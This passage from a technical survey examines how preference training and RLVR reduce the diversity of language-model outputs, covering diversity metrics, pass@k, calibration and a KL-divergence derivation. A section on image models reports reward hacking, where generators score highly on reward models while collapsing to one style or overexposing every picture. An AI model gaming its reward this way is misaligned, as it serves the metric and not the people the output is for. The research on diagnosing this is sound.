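*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the Vendi score is 1 when all n responses are identical and n when they are completely dissimilar. The five river metaphors, at a similarity of 0.9, have one eigenvalue of 0.92 and four of 0.02, which gives a score of 1.5. Five metaphors with five different comparisons, at a typical similarity of 0.7, would still score only 2.4. With a similarity function based on shared words, the five river metaphors would score almost 5. An effective number is easy to interpret, but its reliability depends on the similarity function.

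The Vendi score also weights responses by how common they are. If a model tells one joke 90% of the time and an unrelated joke 10% of the time, its effective number of jokes is 1.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with a parameter called the order, which sets how much rare items count. The same model has 1.9 effective jokes at order 0.1 and 1.1 at infinite order. Researchers can use a low order to check whether a model still gives any unusual answers, or a high order to look for duplicates.

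A fourth measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of responses scores higher when it has more contradictions and fewer implications. This works for opinions and factual claims but is much less useful for fiction, because two very different stories, such as one about a lighthouse and one about a divorce, do not contradict each other.

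Researchers can also ask a language model to judge whether responses differ. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared several methods with human labels. Judges given instructions on which differences matter for each type of task correlated more closely with the human labels (0.93) than embeddings (0.81) or vocabulary measures (0.67) did. Schaeffer and colleagues are warier of such judges because language models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

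The choice of measure can change a conclusion. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective dimensionality of one model's responses in embedding space rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The new prompt may have varied the wording more than the ideas.

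### One prompt, many prompts and many models

Diversity for one prompt is how much a model's responses to the same request differ, usually averaged over many requests, while diversity across prompts is how much its responses to different requests differ. A model that tells a different joke for each topic, but always the same joke for a given topic, has plenty of diversity across prompts but none for any single prompt. If all its jokes share a premise, such as an object going to therapy, it has little of either.

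Diversity between models matters most for society as a whole. Suppose 25 models each repeat a single joke. If the jokes are all different, people who use different models still hear 25 jokes between them, and anyone who is bored can switch. If all 25 models tell the same joke, switching doesn't help. Each model on its own would look equally repetitive in both cases.

### The mystery of text-davinci-002

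The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse became popular partly through a mistake. In 2022 a researcher writing as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the strange behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there was no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to individual tokens. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original GPT-3 only slightly favoured 42. If janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the model often returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

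In the post, janus blamed RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it on this model. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating. Other researchers at Conjecture then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and over a handful of prompts they found no consistent sign that RLHF made outputs less random than other fine-tuning did. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly to the first model's behaviour, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier models. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained those models, so outsiders could not settle the question.

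### A controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They used SFT to teach LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, then trained the SFT model further with RLHF. They also tested best-of-n, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Best-of-n uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps to show whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning reduces diversity.

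One study sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less diverse than the SFT model's, by both distinct n-grams and embedding distance. Across posts, the RLHF model was also less diverse, but by much less. Best-of-n was at least as diverse across posts as SFT, so selection by a reward model does not explain the gap across posts, and the reinforcement learning itself seems to be responsible. Models of several sizes from another family, OPT, showed the same trends.

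The RLHF model was also better at the task. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its summaries more often than the SFT model's, even for news articles, which were not part of the training. The models did not differ meaningfully on the NLI measure. A Reddit post has a limited number of main points, so less variety in its summaries may matter very little to a reader.

For instruction following, which is closer to how people use chatbots, early tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The clearest evidence that RLHF reduces diversity therefore comes from a single narrow task. Kirk and colleagues also tried to restore diversity by raising the weight β of the KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Instead, both quality and the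 diversity of outputs for a single post fell.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require varied output. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) gave several such tasks to Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it. Three came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

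When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the fine-tuned models deviated from an even distribution roughly ten times as much as the pretrained model, or more, and Llama-Instruct chose 7 most of the time. The pretrained model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias. When asked for ten numbers in one response, the fine-tuned models covered the range more evenly, but their lists most often contained no repeats. A random list of ten such numbers usually contains about three repeats, as the pretrained model's lists did.

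This weakness matters little by itself, because a computer program can supply random numbers, but being predictable loses points in a game. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with one hider and one seeker. In both games, the opponent could read each model's probabilities and counter its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

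| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both reduced diversity. In hide and seek, 45 points were lost in SFT and another 36 in DPO, so a comparison with the SFT model alone would miss more than half of the loss. In rock paper scissors, the loss from DPO was about twice the loss from SFT. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether it is measured over individual tokens or whole responses. A later study of Olmo 3, an open family of models, traces the loss stage by stage.

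West and Potts also held poetry contests. For each of four everyday topics, people compared five short poems each from the pretrained model, the full Tülu model and Llama-Instruct. The pretrained model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness and only once for overall preference. Overall preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). Four topics are too few to settle much about poetry, but if the pattern holds more widely, ordinary preference data does little to reward originality, even though raters recognise it when asked.

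### Do all models sound the same?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, replaced artificial tasks with real user requests. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended queries from chatbot logs, more than half of them requests for creative content. They gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per query from each.

Responses from the same model were very similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same query was above 0.8. Responses from different models were not much less similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also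 used several of the same phrases in a description of an iPhone case.

These numbers look less dramatic next to the similarity of 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between responses with different ideas, using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues. By that standard, the least similar pairs of models could be giving quite different answers. But shared topic and tone do not explain all of the similarity. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' results, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The excess similarity is real, but smaller than the original comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

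In the original paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the responses formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what time was compared to in 2,150 responses from those models. Rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the responses were even more concentrated on one idea than it implied. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least variety within individual models, which made it a favourable example for showing low diversity.

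In a revision of October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters only as two prominent regions in a flattened plot and state that the comparison with unrelated prompts is not a proper baseline. But the similarity persists. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model.

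A fair baseline would be human responses to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might also repeat one another. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that responses varied much less across a range of models than across a range of people. This supports the worry about a hivemind, though the tests are narrow and the study measured only one aspect of creativity, the semantic similarity of responses.

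None of this evidence isolates an alignment tax. Jiang and colleagues studied similarity among finished models but did not determine its cause, which could include shared pretraining data, alignment, and contamination by other models' outputs.

Their data on human raters bears more directly on preference training. They collected 31,250 judgements, with 25 people judging each response or pair of responses. Raters often disagreed. The scores of six leading reward models correlated much less well with the average human rating when raters disagreed or when responses were about equally good. If a reward model gives different scores to two responses that people like equally, training will favour the one with the higher score. Part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect, however, because responses of similar quality have similar average ratings, and a correlation shrinks when one of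 the two quantities barely varies.

### Collapse in image models

Preference training can reduce the diversity of generated images as well as text. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues describe image generators that score highly on automated reward models but produce everything in one style or overexpose every picture. They classify this as a form of reward hacking and built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it.

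That diagnosis is plausible for overexposure, since few people want every picture to be too bright. They keep the reward model fixed, learn a correction for its bias in its embedding space, and apply the correction to the reward during training. They report better agreement with human preferences and more diversity. If a flawed reward causes the collapse, fixing the reward can improve both, and the trade-off between quality and variety is not fundamental. The collapse would be harder to fix if people really did prefer a single style.

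### Counting only good answers

Random strings of letters are extremely diverse, and nobody wants them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that a useful measure should count only responses of acceptable quality. They call this effective semantic diversity, and in its simplest form it is:

number of different valid responses / number of all responses

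One test of output diversity used 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which specified the input but not the program's purpose. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the inputs, however different their code looked. Comparing results in this way requires neither embeddings nor language model judges.

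Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work, and those 10 do 9 different things. After reinforcement learning, 24 programs work, and those 24 do 14 different things. Effective diversity has risen from 28% (9/32) to 44% (14/32), but the number of different behaviours per working program has fallen from 0.90 (9/10) to 0.58 (14/24).

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned Llama and Tülu models were less diverse than SFT models by embedding distance when quality was ignored, but more diverse than both SFT and pretrained models when quality was included. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain over SFT, and DPO's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Among working programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates.

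The scoring method explains some of the gain. For their main comparisons, Shypula and colleagues used a score based on pairs of programs, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. Suppose all of a model's working programs do the same thing. If the number that work rises from 4 in 32 to 16 in 32, the score still rises from 0.23 to 0.52.

Their test on 100 creative writing prompts doesn't have this flaw, and preference-tuned models scored higher there too. For stories, the score for each pair is the quality of one story times the quality of the other times their dissimilarity. GPT-4.1 mini rates all three from 0 to 1. Quality counts twice, so if average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, dissimilarity can fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and the score will still go up slightly. The judge is also a preference-trained model, and may give high ratings to the same traits that made the stories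 alike.

Even so, the main argument is sound. Someone who wants 20 working programs, or 20 readable story ideas without sorting through nonsense, will often get more variety from a preference-tuned model than from a pretrained one. For that person, the alignment tax on diversity is negative. The poetry contests suggest that an editor willing to discard most of a model's output to find the most original piece may do better with a pretrained model, whose best poem may be more surprising even if its average poem is worse.

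### When narrowing is wanted

Preference training can improve a model by removing wrong answers, even though this reduces diversity. A model should always name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but if it named Sydney half the time, it would score higher on all four measures described above, including contradictions. A model should also consistently refuse to help with a serious crime, because a rare exception could do a lot of harm. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* therefore defines useful variety differently for each category of task, and its method for increasing variety keeps responses consistent where consistency is desirable.

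Loss of diversity is most clearly harmful in stories, especially when thousands of people receive the same plot. Other tasks fall between factual questions and stories, because only part of the response should vary. For example, ten explanations of why the sky is blue should agree on the physics but explain it in different ways, since a student who did not understand the first explanation needs a different one.

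Diversity is harder to judge on contested questions. If people disagree about euthanasia for good reasons, a model that always argues for one side has narrowed the debate. Always replying that it is up to the individual is no real improvement, because it leaves out the arguments on every side. A single response that sets out the main positions can be better than either, even if the model gives it every time, so low diversity between responses does not prove that a model has dropped minority views. A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating a plain fact as a matter of opinion, as text-davinci-002 did when it answered that there was no one answer to whether bugs are real.

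In games and negotiations, a predictable model serves its user less well. West and Potts suggest that this could be good for safety, because the settings that reward unpredictability are often competitive and sometimes deceptive. If they are right, the same loss of diversity can hurt the model's user and benefit everyone else who deals with it.

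## How lost diversity weakens problem solving and uncertainty estimates

Varied answers can make a model more useful than its average answer suggests, but this benefit is lost if every sample is the same. If a program can check the answers, a user can sample many and keep one that passes. Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer, which may be right even when most samples are wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Disagreement among the samples is also a sign that the answer may be unreliable. Variety also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn only from solutions that appear among its own attempts.

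### Repeated attempts

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A tuned model can outscore its base model when each gets one attempt per problem but fall behind when each gets several. Suppose a benchmark averages scores over two problems. The base model solves each problem 30% of the time, while the tuned model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt, the base model scores 0.30 and the tuned model 0.50. With two attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, at 0.51. With ten, its chance of failing a given problem every time is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so its pass@10 is 0.97. The tuned model still scores 0.50, because extra attempts don't help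 with the problem it cannot solve.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k samples would include a correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One correct answer in ten samples gives a pass@5 of 0.5.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognise the correct answer, such as a programmer with a set of tests. Majority voting doesn't require anyone to check the answers, but it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. In the example, voting over many samples from the base model would solve both problems if every wrong answer came up less than 30% of the time. If one wrong answer came up 40% of the time, voting would almost always choose it. If the tuned model's wrong answer is always the same, voting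 can't change its score on either problem.

### When base models overtake trained ones

The most detailed evidence on repeated attempts comes from RLVR, which uses checkable rewards instead of human preferences. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The RLVR models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts.

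The two kinds of model solved largely the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved, much as in the two-problem example. The crossover can come early, as in *ProxyThinker* (2025), where a vision model trained with reinforcement learning was ahead of its base model only up to four attempts.

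Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at several stages. The Omni-MATH columns below are for problems held out of training, and MATH500 is a separate, easier test. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
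| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later, which suggests that stopping early avoids most of the loss. All six reinforcement learning algorithms in the comparison slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. On Omni-MATH, they ranged from 2.1 points below it to 0.6 above. These results are milder than the paper's general claim that base models do better at large k.

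Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, making unlikely words more likely, until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

### Problems that provide no training signal

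In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt i receives a reward r of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes a success only about 8% of the time. Losing rare solutions therefore makes them harder to recover through training.

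Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then tried three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then continued reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. But the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model could have found that reasoning through reinforcement learning alone.

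### Longer training and less familiar tasks

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. It says earlier experiments often covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Its claim about prolonged training is hard to reconcile with the table above, where more training lowered pass@256. The results may differ because Yue and colleagues' run had no KL penalty and went through the same 2,000 mathematics problems nearly 30 times.

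Longer training also has limits. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming scores suddenly dropped as training continued. Resetting the optimiser and the reference model allowed further progress. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to fall.

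The effect also depends on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RLVR extended what both a 7- and a 32-billion-parameter model could solve on Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task. Such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics or code, so the base model may have had fewer solutions to lose. In *Table-R1* (2025), RLVR raised pass@k on questions about tables at every k up to 32. The base model could still overtake the trained one at larger k, as it did in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, but RLVR helps anyone who samples up to 32 answers to such questions.

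### What success at large k means

Given enough attempts, a model can find the right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among those values would have a 99% chance of hitting the right one within 128 attempts.

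Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.2 but neither at τ = 0.8, while the tuned model covers one at either threshold. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 every threshold counts equally, but at k = 128 the weighted average threshold is below 1%, so a high score requires very little reliability. On five mathematics tasks, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 22.7% for a model trained with GRPO. For problems solved in at least four-fifths of attempts, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

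A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The study compared one main pair of models and used another language model to judge the reasoning, although the researchers checked some judgements by hand.

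Guessing cannot explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23. They also found similar crossovers in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. The base models can probably produce some solutions that training makes rarer, but many of these are so unreliable that only a user who can generate many answers and check them could benefit.

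### Collapse among correct answers

Pass@k can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers, because it stops counting after one success. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a study from October, built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions. In one task, the model must colour the points of a graph so that connected points differ. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording doesn't count as variety. If q is the share of correct answers that use a given solution, their measure of diversity is:

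1 − Σ q²

One measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. It is 0.5 when a model's correct answers are split evenly between two solutions, 0.18 when the split is 90/10, and zero when they all use the same one. Unlike a count of different correct answers, it does not rise simply because the model is right more often.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with each of three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

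Seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also concentrated their answers on very few solutions, each averaging fewer than 1.5 effective solutions on problems with up to 355. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight per graph, but each set of eight produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More sampling barely helped. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, about 500 attempts found between one and four. These tests do not show that RLVR caused the concentration, because they include no earlier versions of the frontier models. But different models settled on different solutions, so combining the answers of two models covered more solutions than either model alone.

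Training favours one solution even when every correct answer earns the same reward, because a solution can earn a reward only when the model produces it. If a solution makes up 5% of a model's answers, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in a group of 16 attempts. Training reinforces common solutions more often, which makes them more common still. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed this effect in a simplified path-finding problem. They found that diversity keeps falling even after a model solves every training problem, and confirmed this prediction with a very small, one-layer model.

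In their analysis, a KL penalty preserves diversity but can reduce accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they increased the penalty's weight. But when Yue and colleagues tested a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Pass@128 depends on accuracy as well as diversity, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that a KL penalty reliably protects diversity.

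This collapse may not matter to a user who needs just one correct answer, but it matters more when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each model, then removed something the answers might rely on, such as an ingredient in a meal-planning problem. Models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have an answer that still worked. The benchmark does not measure whether the extra solutions are worth having, and some could be slower or riskier than the usual one.

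### What carries over to preference training

RLHF and RLVR both maximise an average reward over the model's own answers, and both can subtract a KL penalty. Some RLVR methods, including *DAPO* (2025), omit the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Like RLVR, RLHF learns from the model's own samples, so it should also tend to reinforce answers that are already common. Unequal reward scores for equally good answers add to this tendency.

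DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the sampling argument does not apply to it directly. The crossover points do not carry over to preference training either. Many preference-training tasks, such as writing a story, have no correct answer, so pass@k cannot measure performance on them.

### Reading uncertainty from disagreement

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. If training raises that probability to 95% without adding knowledge, the model becomes overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse.

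Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that split seven to three have an entropy of 0.61. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from an aligned model to each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions. All ten answers formed a single group for 40% of the questions when a program compared their spelling, and for 79% when it compared their embeddings. On questions where the answers form a single group, sampling-based methods separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

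On 200 of the questions, the ten answers from the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B all fell into a single group only 1.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the aligned version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 in the pretrained version to 3.6 in the aligned one. This is good evidence that the training between the two versions reduced variety. It doesn't show that the base model's variety was a useful guide to uncertainty, because if nearly all ten answers differ on almost every question, entropy is always high and also reveals little about which answers are wrong. Agreement can also be appropriate. For example, all ten answers to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds correctly explained that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

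The size of the effect is much less certain than the headline range suggests. When Liu grouped answers by whether they implied one another, only 6–9% of questions had a single group. The main tests limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 reduced the single-group rate from 32% to 8%. Four other aligned models had rates between 0.5% and 5.5% on the spelling measure, so Qwen3-14B may be unusual. All the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Liu ran them in compressed 4-bit form.

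The grouping methods raise further doubts. Two embedding models put all the answers to a question in one group for 78% and 92% of the same 50 questions, and Liu presents this as confirmation. But the numbers of groups they found for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the two models found variety in different questions. Liu also reports that the 40% figure rises to 55% under a stricter similarity threshold, although a stricter threshold should merge fewer answers. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is more convincing because both used the same method and settings.

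An alternative that needs only one answer is to measure the model's uncertainty about each token as it writes. On the TruthfulQA questions with a single group, wrong answers had higher token uncertainty than right ones 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The measure worked better on GSM8K, where keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest token uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half instead raised it to 96.0%.

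## Mode-seeking: what the training objective asks for

To explain the loss of diversity, we first need to work out which distribution over responses would solve the training objective exactly, since that depends on both the reward and the KL penalty. Researchers often blame the penalty because it compares the policy with the reference model in the direction known as mode-seeking. This is partly right, but it leaves out the reward and misdescribes the penalty.

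### Two directions of KL divergence

Let p be a target distribution and q a model that a developer fits to it. There are two ways to measure the divergence between them:

reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = average of log(q(y)/p(y)), with y drawn from q

forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = average of log(p(y)/q(y)), with y drawn from p

Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, but they weight mistakes differently. Reverse KL is large when the model often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. It is less sensitive to omissions, because outputs the model never produces don't enter the average. Forward KL is large when the model gives too little probability to outputs that are common under the target.

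In the textbook example, the target has two equal peaks, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, so it has only one peak and cannot match the target. The table compares two ways of placing the Gaussian.

| Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Wide (mean 0, standard deviation 3.2) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

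Minimising reverse KL favours the narrow curve, which matches one peak and misses the other. Minimising forward KL favours the wide curve, which covers both peaks but is highest at zero, where the target has almost no probability. This is why people call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for a similar case. Suppose the target is a mixture of parts that do not overlap, and the model can reproduce only one of them. Choosing a part with weight w gives a reverse KL of −log w. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergences are 0.51 and 0.92, so minimising reverse KL means choosing the heavier part. A model that could reproduce the whole mixture would have a divergence of zero, so minimising reverse KL leads to a single mode only when the model is too limited to match them all.

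### The usual explanation

Pretraining and SFT minimise a forward KL, from the training text to the model, whereas the RLHF penalty is a reverse KL. The usual explanation of mode collapse builds on this contrast:

1. The RLHF objective contains a reverse KL divergence.
2. Minimising reverse KL makes a model settle on one mode.
3. RLHF therefore makes a model settle on one mode.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies the same reasoning to RLVR, arguing that its methods are susceptible to mode collapse because they minimise reverse KL.

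The argument fails if the reverse KL it refers to is the penalty, because the penalty is zero only when the policy equals the reference model, with all of its variety. In the example of two equally likely coffee jokes, shifting probability towards either joke increases the penalty. If every response had the same reward, the best policy would be the unchanged reference model. Collapse also happens without a penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies it with β set to zero, to isolate the effect of maximising reward.

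However, the penalty does little to stop rare responses from becoming rarer. Suppose joke B's share has fallen from 50% to 1%, which gives a reverse KL of 0.64. If its share then falls to 0.1%, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, which adds just 0.005 reward points to the penalty at β = 0.1. The forward KL rises from 1.6 to 2.8. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during reinforcement learning and found that raising β reduced the reverse KL much faster than the forward KL. The penalty can therefore be small even when the trained model covers the reference model's responses poorly.

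The argument has a stronger version, because training also minimises a reverse KL to a different distribution, one that takes the reward into account.

### Deriving the target distribution

The derivation below is for a single prompt, so it leaves out x. All averages are over responses drawn from the policy π. The RLHF objective is:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · E[log π(y) − log πref(y)]

Taking out a factor of −β gives:

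J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log πref(y) − r(y)/β]

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the last two terms combine:

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log(πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The product πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it does not generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives:

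J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

Z does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise J is to reduce the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ π*). That divergence is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the target distribution for both RLHF and DPO.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. At β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 × e^0.9 = 0.74 and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 2.30, gives the target probabilities in the second row of the table.

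| | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

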